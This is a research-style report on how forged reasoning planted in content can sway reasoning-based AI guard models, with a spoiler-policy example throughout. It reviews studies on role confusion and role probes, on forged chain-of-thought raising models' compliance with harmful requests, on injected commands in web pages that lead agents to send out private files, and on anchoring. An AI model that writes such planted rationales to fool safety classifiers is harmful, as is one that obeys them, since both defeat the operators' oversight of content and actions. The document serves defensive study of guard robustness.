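# Forged reasoning aimed at AI guard models: how planted rationales can sway a safety verdict

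## What is a reasoning guard model, and what is forged reasoning?

A guard model is a language model that labels text instead of answering it. It works alongside another model or behind a website's comment box, and marks prompts, responses or actions as allowed or not allowed under a written set of rules, called a policy. The operator's software uses the label to decide whether to publish the post, withhold the answer or send the case to a person. Since early 2025, developers have increasingly built reasoning guard models, which write out their reasoning before or together with the final label. The written reasoning is called the chain of thought, and the final label is called the verdict.

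A guard model's reasoning is text, like the content it judges. Whoever writes that content can therefore include a planted rationale, which is a passage that argues for a particular verdict. If the passage imitates the guard's own chain of thought or an earlier analysis, it is forged reasoning. The guard may then continue the supplied argument instead of examining the content independently.

For example, an online film forum might ban posts that give away an ending or a major twist without a warning in the title. A member posts a review that names the murderer in a new thriller, with no warning. A note below the review claims that somebody has already checked the post and found nothing wrong. The correct verdict is still "violation", because the note doesn't change what the review gives away.

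### Guards that label and guards that reason

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines the usual task formally. A user sends a prompt X to a target model F, which returns a response S = F(X). The guard model G reads both and returns three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response refuses the request. The film forum needs only one label, for whether the post breaks the spoiler rule. A guard can make two kinds of error, letting a bad item through (a false pass) or stopping an acceptable one (a false block).

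Most earlier guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard series, return only the label. Developers train these classifiers on thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, a traditional classifier does not receive the policy itself. It infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common.

A reasoning guard model generates a chain of thought r from the input x, and then a verdict y from both. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, writes this as a joint probability, which in condensed form is

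P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) · P(y | x, r).

The input thus affects the verdict both directly and through the reasoning the guard generates from it. Na adds a point from information theory: since the guard produces the chain of thought r from the input x, r cannot contain any information about the correct label that x did not already contain. At best, it makes the answer easier to compute. The chain of thought is therefore not independent evidence about the film review. Its claims come from the policy, the model's training and the submission, which includes the note.

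Some recent guards keep the benefit of reasoning without writing it out before the verdict. *DT-Guard* (2026) uses written reasoning in training but outputs only labels when deployed. The guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) decides first, reconstructs a readable explanation only on request, and never feeds that explanation back into the decision. A planted passage still reaches these guards as input, but there is no written reasoning for it to blend into before the verdict.

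### One classification, from policy to verdict

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight reasoning guard models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, which anyone can download and run. They are fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's general gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) recommends using them to classify content against a supplied policy, not to chat with end users. OpenAI gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating, which is similar to the film forum's problem.

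The forum's operator starts by writing the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends including an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violations from acceptable posts, and short examples near the boundary. A review that praises an ending without describing it would be a good example of an acceptable post. The guide reports that the models can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), though 400 to 600 worked better in early testing. The policy goes into the system message, the slot for the operator's instructions.

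The content goes into the user message. In the software described on the *gpt-oss-safeguard* page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, this message is a single string with no separate field for context, so any surrounding conversation has to go inside it. If the forum's software passes along everything the member submitted, the guard model receives the review and the note beneath it together.

The model then writes its chain of thought in a reasoning channel, with the reasoning effort set by the operator to low, medium or high. In a sound chain of thought about the film review, the model would work out what the policy counts as a spoiler, find the sentence that names the murderer, and note that the title has no warning.

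The model gives its verdict last, in a separate output channel. The operator chooses whether it is a bare 0 or 1, a label with the number of the broken rule, or a fuller record with a short rationale. Software then has to extract the verdict from the generated text. Mozilla.ai's version treats the content as failing the check if it finds no verdict. It supplies no probability score, because the model emits a discrete verdict, so a false pass obtained by a misleading note comes back in the same form as a sound one, with nothing to show that the case was close.

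GuardReasoner, the other main guard in this report, also reasons before it labels, but it has three fixed tasks, which are to detect harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. Enforcing a spoiler rule is not one of them. To build its training data, Liu and colleagues started with four existing datasets that had labels but no reasoning. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each prompt and response with the correct labels and asked it to write the intermediate steps. This produced about 127,000 training samples with 460,000 reasoning steps, or between three and four steps per sample on average.

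Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to produce the reasoning steps and then the labels. In the second stage, the tuned model answered the same samples several times, and the researchers kept those it got right only some of the time. They trained it to prefer the right answers and the reasoning that led to them, giving more weight to samples with more wrong answers. For the first-stage dataset, GPT-4o was given the correct label before it wrote each rationale, so it wrote every rationale to support that label.

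### Why developers wanted the reasoning

The main appeal of reasoning guard models was that their rules could be changed without retraining. The film forum could exempt twists that appear in a trailer by editing one paragraph, whereas a traditional classifier would need retraining. OpenAI modeled gpt-oss-safeguard on an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and reports that it can update that tool's policies in less time than it would take to retrain a classifier.

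Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) measured the benefit of reasoning in *Safety Through Reasoning*. At NVIDIA, they trained the same Llama model on the same data with and without reasoning, and scored both versions by F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that penalises missed violations and false alarms. On two benchmarks of custom policies, the reasoning version averaged 0.878, against 0.845 for the version without reasoning. On ordinary safety benchmarks the gap was much smaller, 0.841 against 0.832. That pattern makes sense if reasoning helps mainly where the rule is unfamiliar. *LPG* (2026) describes how the guard must read a possibly long document, identify the clauses that apply, and base its verdict on them.

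Reasoning also cut the need for labelled examples. Sreedhar and colleagues found that models trained on 5,000 samples with reasoning performed as well as those trained on the full dataset, and that training on 500 came within 3% of that performance. This would help a small forum with few past decisions to learn from. It matters less for a large platform, because classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, as OpenAI concedes.

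Reasoning guards were also expected to give verdicts that people could audit. A moderator who can read why the guard flagged a post can also see where it went wrong. Liu and colleagues gave three annotators GuardReasoner's explanations for cases in which its prediction contradicted the dataset's label, and asked them to label the cases again. The annotators agreed 93.8% of the time, and the corrections exposed mislabelled data. But Liu and colleagues call this a crude proxy for explainability, because it shows only that people agreed with a prediction after reading an argument for it. *ConsisGuard* (2026) sets a stricter standard with two requirements, neither of which can be taken for granted: the rationale must apply the policy correctly, and the decision must follow from the rationale.

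Some developers also hoped reasoning would make guards harder to manipulate, which forged reasoning calls into question. *RSafe* (2025), for example, aimed to use deliberate reasoning to make a guard more robust under adversarial conditions and against new categories of harm.

Writing out reasoning takes time and computation. The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner wrote about 260 tokens per query, compared with 17 for a label-only model, and took 36 milliseconds rather than 14. *LPG* measured a slowdown of more than ten times for GuardReasoner and a similar guard. OpenAI reduces the computation by running small, fast classifiers first and using the reasoning model only on what they flag. Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute in some of its launches.

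Na doubts that the chain of thought improves accuracy at all. Using GuardReasoner's own training data, he trained one small Llama model to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and another to give the verdict alone. The first scored 81.35 on a 100-point F1 scale, and the second scored 81.42. When he had a reasoning guard rewrite its chain from scratch, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. Na concludes that the guard's verdict may be fixed before the chain begins, and that the chain then justifies it.

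These results differ from those of Liu and colleagues, whose reasoning model of the same size scored more than six points higher than a label-only one. Much of the disagreement comes from the comparison model. Their label-only version scored 74.71, nearly seven points below Na's, so the apparent value of reasoning depends heavily on how good the label-only guard is. Na's paper is a single-author preprint, and it doesn't test general reasoning models like gpt-oss-safeguard or policies supplied at run time, where Sreedhar and colleagues saw the larger gain. It does give a reason for caution about how forged text works. If a guard's verdict is largely settled while it reads the input, a planted passage could sway the verdict at that stage, and the chain of thought would only record the result.

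### Role tags and the single stream of tokens

A person who moderates the film forum sees the rules on one page and the post on another, but a language model receives both in the same input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this input as one continuous stream of tokens that contains instructions, user messages, retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning. The system divides the stream with role tags, which are markers that indicate who wrote the text that follows.

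The gpt-oss models use a format called harmony. OpenAI's documentation lists five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool) and ranks them in that order for when instructions conflict. The assistant role covers the model's own output, and channels within it separate the chain of thought from the final answer. Before the model runs, software converts the messages into a single sequence, using reserved tokens to mark where each message begins, who wrote it and where it ends. For the film forum, the sequence contains the spoiler policy, then the review and the note, then the guard's reasoning and verdict, with only tags between the note and the reasoning.

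Each tag also indicates how the model should treat the text that follows. According to Ye and colleagues, a user tag marks outside text that may be hostile, a tool tag marks material to take into account but never obey, and a reasoning tag marks the model's own thinking, to be trusted and acted upon. Harmony's ranking can mislead here because it places the assistant below the user. The ranking determines whose instructions prevail, but a chain of thought influences the model in a different way, because the model continues from that text.

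Models sometimes receive their own earlier reasoning as input. According to the harmony documentation, developers should pass the chain of thought back after a tool call so the model can continue from it, and should generally drop it once the model has given a final answer. A single classification like the film forum's has no earlier reasoning to pass back. The guard writes nothing until it has read the whole post, so any passage in the post that reads like the guard's thinking must come from someone else.

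Developers can also add their own markers. *HazardAuditor* (2026), a guard for agents that operate computers, places the record of the agent's behaviour inside a delimiter that marks it as untrusted, then writes a rationale and a verdict. The delimiter is also just text in the model's input, so it helps only if the model treats the enclosed record as untrusted.

### Four kinds of planted material

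The simplest kind of forged reasoning is a short phrase like those models often use to begin their reasoning. Placed beneath the film review, it would not mention spoilers or the rule. It is not strictly a planted rationale because it contains no argument, so it could change the verdict only through its form.

An argument for a verdict gives a reason for it. The member might explain, in their own voice, that the review spoils nothing because the trailer already revealed the murderer. This is a planted rationale but not a forgery, because the member isn't pretending to be anyone else. It may even be correct. If the policy exempts whatever the trailer shows, the guard should consider the argument, so a guard that discarded every argument it found in a post would sometimes block posts wrongly.

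If the writer presents the same argument as a chain of thought, it imitates the guard's own reasoning. The passage would appear to consider the spoiler rule, work through the review and reach a verdict, as the guard would. The reasons may be no better than before, but they now seem to come from the guard.

The film forum's note contains a claimed earlier finding. Such a claim need not include any reasons. It reports the result of a supposed check and relies on the authority of whoever supposedly carried it out: a moderator, another program, or the guard itself on a previous occasion. These claims are sometimes true, because many platforms screen posts in stages. The wording alone cannot show whether a claim is true, but its source can. A forum with a real earlier result could give it to the guard in a part of the input that members cannot write to, whereas a note inside the post has only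 the member's word behind it.

Unlike a command, such as an order to approve the review, none of these tells the guard what to do. The survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes injected instructions from interference with the reasoning itself. A guard that never obeys instructions found in the content is, in principle, protected against commands. That rule doesn't protect it from the forum's note, which gives no orders and is presented as information, because the guard's whole job is to read the content for information.

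Fake policy text is a passage written to look like one of the forum's own rules, perhaps with an exemption for older films. It changes the rule, while forged reasoning leaves the rule alone and misstates what follows from it. Ye and colleagues list user messages that imitate system instructions as a known form of attack. A guard could check every supposed rule against the real policy in its system message, reject the false exemption, and still accept the forged reasoning in the note.

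A guard should give the note no weight in either direction. It should return "violation" for the review that names the murderer, with or without the note, and it should not flag a harmless review just because the author claimed that somebody had checked it. Researchers can measure how far a guard falls short of this by its flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when only the added text changes.

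## Can a model tell its own reasoning from text that imitates it?

In principle, a guard can use the role tags to identify its own words, without having to judge by style. A guard that relied on the tags would treat the film forum's note as part of the submission, even if the note read exactly like the guard's own thinking.

Earlier research found that moving an instruction from one role to another often leaves a model's output unchanged. Ye and colleagues point out that the model may either misidentify who wrote the text or identify the writer correctly but still give the text too much weight. To find out which happens, they measured the model's internal state while it processed the text. They concluded that models often misidentify the writer because they infer it from how the text sounds more than from its tag, which they call role confusion.

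### Perceiving a role and memorising an attack

The study is about prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in a model's input to change what the model does. A typical case is a command hidden in a web page that an AI agent opens for its user. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways the agent could resist the command. With role perception, the agent identifies the whole page as outside data and ignores any command in it, however it is worded. With attack memorisation, the agent recognises that the command resembles attacks from its training.

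On the film forum, a guard with either ability would return "violation" if the note beneath the review were of a familiar kind. Only role perception would reliably protect the guard from a note unlike anything in its training data. A test that uses only well-known tricks therefore can't show which ability a guard has.

Ye and colleagues think current models rely on memorisation. They cite a study in which people who could keep revising their attacks succeeded almost every time against models with near-perfect scores on standard benchmarks. Memorisation would produce that gap, but a persistent tester can also find weaknesses unrelated to roles, so the case for role confusion depends mostly on the internal measurements.

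### How a role probe works

Each layer of a language model computes a hidden state for every token in the text. The hidden state is a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text from those numbers. Ye and colleagues built probes to predict whether a token's role was system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool.

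To train these probes, the researchers took passages of web text unrelated to chat, such as an announcement of a barbecue class, and put each passage under all five tags. Because the words were identical, any consistent difference between the hidden states had to come from the tags. In ordinary conversations, text under the reasoning tag also sounds like reasoning, so a probe trained on them could score well by picking up style and learn nothing about tags. For each model, the researchers used 250 passages of 1,024 tokens, which gave 1,250 tagged sequences, and added random filler where a token's position might have revealed its role.

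The probe is a multinomial logistic regression. For a token t with hidden state h_t, it estimates the probability of role r as

P(r | h_t) = exp(w_r · h_t + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h_t + b_s),

where the sum runs over the five roles, and training sets the weights w_r and the constant b_r for each role. The classifier is linear because it scores each role by a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. In geometric terms, each role has its own direction, and a hidden state that lies further along that direction gets a higher score for the role. The CoTness of a token is the probability of the reasoning role:

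CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h_t).

Userness, Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness are the corresponding probabilities for the other roles. Ye and colleagues mostly report these scores for a layer midway through the model. They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on web passages it had not seen in training and could identify the roles in a real, correctly tagged conversation.

### Style against tags

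The first results come from one conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two general models that gpt-oss-safeguard is based on. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, the user's messages 3%, and the model's answers 5%.

When Ye and colleagues then removed every tag, the reasoning text still averaged 83% CoTness. The score should have fallen sharply, because the probe had learned only what tags do to a hidden state. Finally, they put the whole conversation inside user tags, and the reasoning text averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. This last condition is closest to the film forum, where a passage imitating the guard's reasoning would also arrive under a user tag.

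Researchers conclude that gpt-oss-20b has no separate internal features for text tagged as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning. The tag and the writing style both move the model's hidden state in the same direction, and the style moves it further.

They repeated the experiment on a larger scale with different roles. They ran 200 conversations from two public collections through four open-weight models, first with correct tags and then with everything inside tool tags. The second run reproduces the usual attack on an agent, where text that sounds like a user's command arrives in a tool's output. If the models identified roles by tags alone, Userness would fall to about zero and Toolness would rise to about 100%.

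| Model | Userness of user-style text under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The false tags lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. The models' own answers were even less affected, with Assistantness staying between 85% and 98% under tool tags. But this replication did not measure CoTness, so the finding that reasoning style outweighs a user tag comes from gpt-oss-20b alone.

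Position can also mislead a model. When Ye and colleagues placed a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens into the input of gpt-oss-20b, the prompt averaged about 5% Systemness, while untagged text at the very beginning scored close to 100%. Even a system prompt in its normal place scored lower as it went on. A guard that receives a policy of several hundred tokens in its system message might therefore only weakly register the later clauses as the operator's instructions, although the study did not test such policies.

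The percentages are easy to overinterpret. A probe's five probabilities must add up to 100%, so it cannot classify a passage as "reasoning-like text inside a user message". The probe also reads only the directions it learned in a hidden state of thousands of numbers, so the model may still encode the true tag in another direction. The experiment does show that style dominates the directions that tags normally affect.

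### Forged reasoning and the model's response

Ye and colleagues next tested whether role confusion changes what models do, using 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the plain requests, but with about 60% on average when forged reasoning was added.

In gpt-oss-20b, the forged passages averaged 79% CoTness even though they arrived in user messages, while the model's genuine reasoning averaged 68%. In a later write-up of the study, Ye and colleagues suggest that the model's stylistic habits were more concentrated in the imitations than in its real reasoning. CoTness also started low and rose through each passage, so a one-line note like the film forum's might end before CoTness rose much.

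The researchers then varied the style and the argument separately. In one test, they had each forged passage reworded to keep its argument but remove the model's habits of expression. Its CoTness fell to 29% and its Userness rose to 63%, so the model now represented it mainly as user text. Compliance fell from 61% to 10%. In another test, they kept the style but replaced the justification with an absurd one, based on an irrelevant fact such as the user's clothing or the time of day. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones.

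Changing the style thus lowered the forgeries' success rate by 51 percentage points, while replacing a plausible reason with an absurd one lowered it by only 3. If the models had examined the passage as a claim from outside, they should have rejected the absurd reasons much more often. Ye and colleagues infer that the models treated the passage as a conclusion they had already reached and acted on it without examining it.

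This is good evidence that the models gave the reasons little scrutiny. But the plausible justifications rested on invented rules, so the experiment compared bad reasons that looked relevant with bad reasons that didn't. A guard has the real policy and could check an invented rule against it, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would.

### How much of the effect is style?

The full rewording changed more than style in the narrow sense, because its instructions also called for less repetition and fewer unusual terms. A passage that repeats its conclusion may be more persuasive for that reason alone, whoever seems to have written it.

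Ye and colleagues also made narrower edits to the passages for gpt-oss-20b. Changing only the sentence structure lowered CoTness from 79% to 42% and the success rate from 61% to 26%. Replacing a single two-word phrase lowered CoTness to 65% and success to 42%, while changing the pronouns made little difference. The two-word edit is the most telling because it can hardly have weakened the argument or removed much repetition. So style clearly contributes something, though the full rewording may well exaggerate how much.

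Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Fully reworded passages have 20% CoTness in the comparison of narrow edits but 29% in the main analysis. The original forgeries succeed 61% of the time on gpt-oss-20b in the narrow-edit comparison, but more than 80% of the time on the gpt-oss models in the main experiment. Neither discrepancy changes the direction of the results, but the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

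Ye and colleagues also grouped all 626 attempts, which included an original and a reworded version for each request, into bands by the CoTness of the forged text. In the lowest band 9% succeeded, and in the highest 90%. CoTness is measured from the input alone, so it predicts the outcome before the model writes anything. However, the two versions differ greatly in both CoTness and success. The lowest bands probably contain mostly reworded passages and the highest mostly originals, so part of the rise from 9% to 90% is the effect of rewording counted a second time.

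Their experiment with an agent avoids this problem. In 1,000 attempts, they placed the same command to send out a private file inside web pages and varied only the text around it. Some of that text stated who the command came from. Success rose from 2% when the command's Userness was lowest to 70% when it was highest. Userness still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role the surrounding text claimed.

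The agent experiment also suggests a second way the film forum's note could work. In it, a plain statement about where a text comes from raised the Userness of the command next to it, without any imitation of style. The note also makes a statement about a source, because it attributes a finding to a moderator. But the experiment measured whether a model obeyed a command, and the note contains no command.

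None of these tests proves that role confusion causes the compliance. Ye and colleagues changed the wording of the input, and both the probe's CoTness score and the model's behaviour changed. The wording might have affected the two independently. A more direct test would keep the text fixed, shift the hidden state along the reasoning direction, and check whether the behaviour changes. The paper reports no such experiment.

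### Evidence from other models

A linear probe works only if the model's representations of different roles are linearly separable. Ye and colleagues report that user text and assistant text were clearly separable in every model they tested, but the reasoning role was separable in fewer, and gpt-oss-20b was unusually good at separating all the roles. The CoTness results come from gpt-oss-20b, so they represent a favourable case. In a model with a less distinct reasoning role, forged reasoning might have less effect, or it might have the same effect and the probe would miss it.

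In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI tried role probes on two other open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They gave each model 2,000 injected commands and compared the commands' Systemness with that of 1,000 harmless texts. They measured the difference by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Qwen, the AUROC was 0.822 for attacks that succeeded and 0.631 for attacks that failed. On Gemma, it was 0.802 for attacks that succeeded and 0.757 for those that failed.

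Successful attacks thus looked more like system text inside the model, as role confusion predicts. But the evidence is indirect, because it concerns Systemness rather than CoTness. Gupta and Tembey caution that the scores may also reflect wording, length or type of attack. They had replaced some failed attacks with successful variants that added text to make the command seem authoritative. These variants made up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma, so the successful attacks already differed in wording from the failed ones.

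Gupta and Tembey also tested a detector that other researchers had designed to detect whether an injection is present. It identified failed attacks better than successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.898 against 0.637 on Qwen. One explanation is that models refuse the attacks they recognise, while less obvious ones get through. A model that relied on memorised patterns rather than perception would behave this way.

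Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence on the other side in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They placed a wrong intermediate claim, such as a false multiplication, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs, they also repeated the claim verbatim in a user message, a tool response or a block of system memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 cases in each. In 10 of the combinations, repeating the claim in at least one of these places made the model significantly more likely to name the error and reject it, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

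This could not have happened if models ignored role labels, but the comparison mixes two changes, since the claim is both repeated and given a new label. Chen and colleagues tried to separate these effects on one model, Qwen2.5-72B, and found that part of the gain came from setting the claim apart from its surroundings and part from the role label itself. They counted only explicit corrections, and models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. The label therefore affected whether models openly challenged the claim more than whether they answered correctly.

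The two studies can be reconciled. A false multiplication has almost no style, so the tag is the main sign of who wrote it. The barbecue announcement in the probe's training data also had little style, and its tags left a clear trace in the hidden state. Forged reasoning has a strong style that contradicts its tag, and in the tomato conversation the style outweighed the tag. If so, tags would matter most for the short, neutral claims in a post and least for a long passage that imitates the guard.

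If this reading is correct, role confusion is a more serious problem for a guard. Chen and colleagues found that models challenge a wrong claim less often when it appears in their own reasoning. A forged passage that the guard represented as its own reasoning might escape challenge in the same way. Nobody has tested this combination directly, and the result for gpt-oss-20b gives it little support. That model rejected the wrong claim 77% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, and none of the outside labels raised that rate significantly.

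Models may have other ways to recognise their own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, language models recognise and react to text they generated. One experiment used prefill, which is text placed at the start of a model's output for it to continue. The researchers told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50% chance they had written the opening of its response, and asked it to decide whether they had. The prompt suggested looking for unnatural phrasing, abrupt changes of style and an unfamiliar voice. A good imitation would lack those signs, so success on this task would not show that a model can recognise forged reasoning in its own style.

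### From chat models to guards

All of these experiments used chat models or agents, whose task differs from a guard's. The requests in the main experiment asked the model to do something harmful, and the forged passage gave it a reason to comply. A guard judges content without carrying out requests in it. For the film review, a forged passage would have to change the guard's answer to a factual question, whether the review reveals the ending, and the guard can check this by reading the review.

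The risk probably also varies between guards. The gpt-oss-safeguard models may represent roles the way gpt-oss does, though training on classification could have changed this. GuardReasoner learned to reason from GPT-4o's reasoning, so text in the style of gpt-oss might not resemble its own. The four models that Ye and colleagues probed had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, which excludes the much smaller GuardReasoner models and the larger closed models.

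Researchers could partly answer this question by using the existing method to train role probes on gpt-oss-safeguard, measure the CoTness of a forged passage beneath a film review, and compare that score with the flip rate. Ye and colleagues propose a similar use of probes to evaluate defences. If a guard resisted forged passages after extra training but the passages still had high CoTness, the guard would probably have learned to recognise an attack. If their CoTness fell and their Userness rose, the guard's perception of roles would have improved.

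The same uncertainty applies to newer models. By June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models could mostly resist forged reasoning. Their impression is that these models have learned to distrust text that sounds like reasoning, including their own reasoning, rather than become better at perceiving roles. Outsiders cannot check this with role probes, which need hidden states that the developers of closed models do not release.

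## Why does deliberation carry on from a conclusion it is handed?

Role confusion may explain why a guard treats a stranger's passage as its own thinking, but it doesn't fully explain why the guard then builds on the passage instead of checking it. Even text the guard correctly attributes to a forum member can influence what it writes next, because a reasoning model's verdict depends on which line of reasoning it happens to start.

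### The verdict as a mixture of reasoning paths

A reasoning model normally chooses each token at random from the likely candidates, so it can write a different chain of thought each time it reads the same post. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, describe such a model as a distribution over many possible chains, and argue that a single chain is not enough to show what caused an answer. The probability of a verdict is a sum over all the paths r that the guard might take:

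P(verdict | policy, content) = Σ_r P(r | policy, content) × P(verdict | policy, content, r).

The first factor is the probability that the guard takes path r, and the second is the probability that this path ends in the given verdict. Text that makes some paths more likely can therefore change the verdict, even if it doesn't affect where each path leads.

Suppose the guard can reason about the film review in two ways. On careful paths it searches the review for spoilers, and it flags the violation 95% of the time. On the other paths it starts by assuming that the post is fine, and flags the violation only 20% of the time. If the guard takes a careful path in 90% of runs, it flags the review with probability

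0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875.

Now suppose the note beneath the review reduces the share of careful paths to 40%:

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.50.

The false pass rate has risen from 12.5% to 50%, although neither kind of path has become less reliable. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any guard that samples its reasoning.

The note could also act through the second factor. If the guard still took careful paths in 90% of runs but caught the violation in only 53% of those, it would again flag the review in about half of all runs. Someone who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell which factor the note had changed.

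Macar and colleagues isolated the part of a hint's effect that passes through the reasoning. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each picked a chain of reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint, gave the model the opening sentences of that chain, and had it finish the reasoning 100 times. The more of the chain they included, the more often the model chose the wrong answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence.

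The hint had biased the reasoning itself, and the bias persisted without the hint. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, appeared 30% less often in hinted chains. If the film forum's note worked the same way, a moderator could read the guard's whole chain of thought and find no reference to the note. But the researchers chose questions and chains in which the hint had worked, so the experiment shows how a hint can act through the reasoning, but not how often it does.

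A planted passage can have little effect in this way if nearly every reasoning path leads to the same verdict. Na found that a rewritten chain changed the majority verdict on only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that this is usually the case for the guard he tested. Borderline posts are the most likely exceptions.

Researchers use "chain-of-thought hijacking" for two effects. In one, someone supplies reasoning that the model adopts as its own. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the other, in which long stretches of harmless reasoning weaken a model's safety response. The film forum's note is closer to the first, because it is short and offers the guard a conclusion to adopt.

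### Anchoring in people and language models

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a similar effect in human judgement, called anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises the effect: an arbitrary initial value shifts a person's later estimates toward it. One common explanation is that people form a quick judgement from the first information they receive, then deliberately correct it, but not by enough. Researchers who apply the term to language models are describing behaviour and need not assume that the same process causes it.

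Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions. For 60 of them, the anchor concerned the quantity the model had to estimate. The model might first say whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimate the number. For the other 40, the anchor was an unrelated number placed before the question, such as a slot machine result before a question about a pelican's weight. The researchers generally asked each question 100 times under each condition.

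To measure the effect of the related anchors, they used an index from psychology:

A = |median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|.

An index of 0 means the typical answer ignored the anchor, and an index of 1 means it moved as far as the anchor did. Human studies usually find values between 0.4 and 0.6. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. For unrelated numbers, they required a statistically significant change that averaged more than 20%.

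| Model | Anchored, related anchor | Anchored, unrelated number | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates of the 11, though GPT-4o's was only slightly higher. Unrelated numbers rarely shifted their answers, but related anchors still did on about a third of the questions. The film forum's note is more like a related anchor because it concerns what the guard has to decide.

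Huang and colleagues, however, chose questions the models probably couldn't answer, and a model with no better information might reasonably take a suggested value as a clue. The guard has better information, because the review is in front of it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* cites earlier evidence that models with low confidence are susceptible to anchors even when their answers are accurate, while confident models can resist anchors even when their answers are wrong. On that evidence, if the review plainly names the murderer, the guard's verdict would be fairly safe from the note. If the review only hints at who the murderer is, the verdict would be more exposed.

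Other studies also find that anchoring is common, but they differ on how much reasoning reduces it. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured how anchors changed the probabilities that six open models assigned to possible answers, and found mostly positive effects that varied widely between models. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reviews conflicting results on reasoning: Takenami and colleagues saw less anchoring when reasoning models negotiated prices, whereas Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models despite chain-of-thought prompts and instructions to ignore the anchor.

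*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six human biases in four model families and found that only anchoring appeared in the same direction as in people. Telling the models to restate the anchor before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions that tested it, which no amount of extra thinking did. Five questions are too few to establish the effect, and the reduction fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

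The case closest to a guard's is a judge model that grades the quality of answers and sees an earlier grade in its input. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower scores when they saw metadata about a previous score. The metadata also framed the task as a revision, which may explain part of the effect, so the experiment doesn't isolate the influence of the earlier score. A note about an earlier check likewise reports a result and implies that the guard is only reviewing it.

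### The influence of the first steps

If a planted conclusion works by changing the path of the reasoning, it should matter most at the start of the chain. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 64 chains for each of 60 competition mathematics problems from two open reasoning models. They cut each chain off after its first step and had the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, the final answer's accuracy was 40% lower on average. Hard problems could cause both the early and final errors, but the drop was still 33% among the easiest problems.

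In their next experiment, Liao and colleagues came close to handing a model a conclusion. They took the summary that a model had written after solving a problem correctly, deleted the sentences that stated the answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new reasoning chain. In a second version, they also changed the correct answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time from the first version, but only 28.5% from the second. Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

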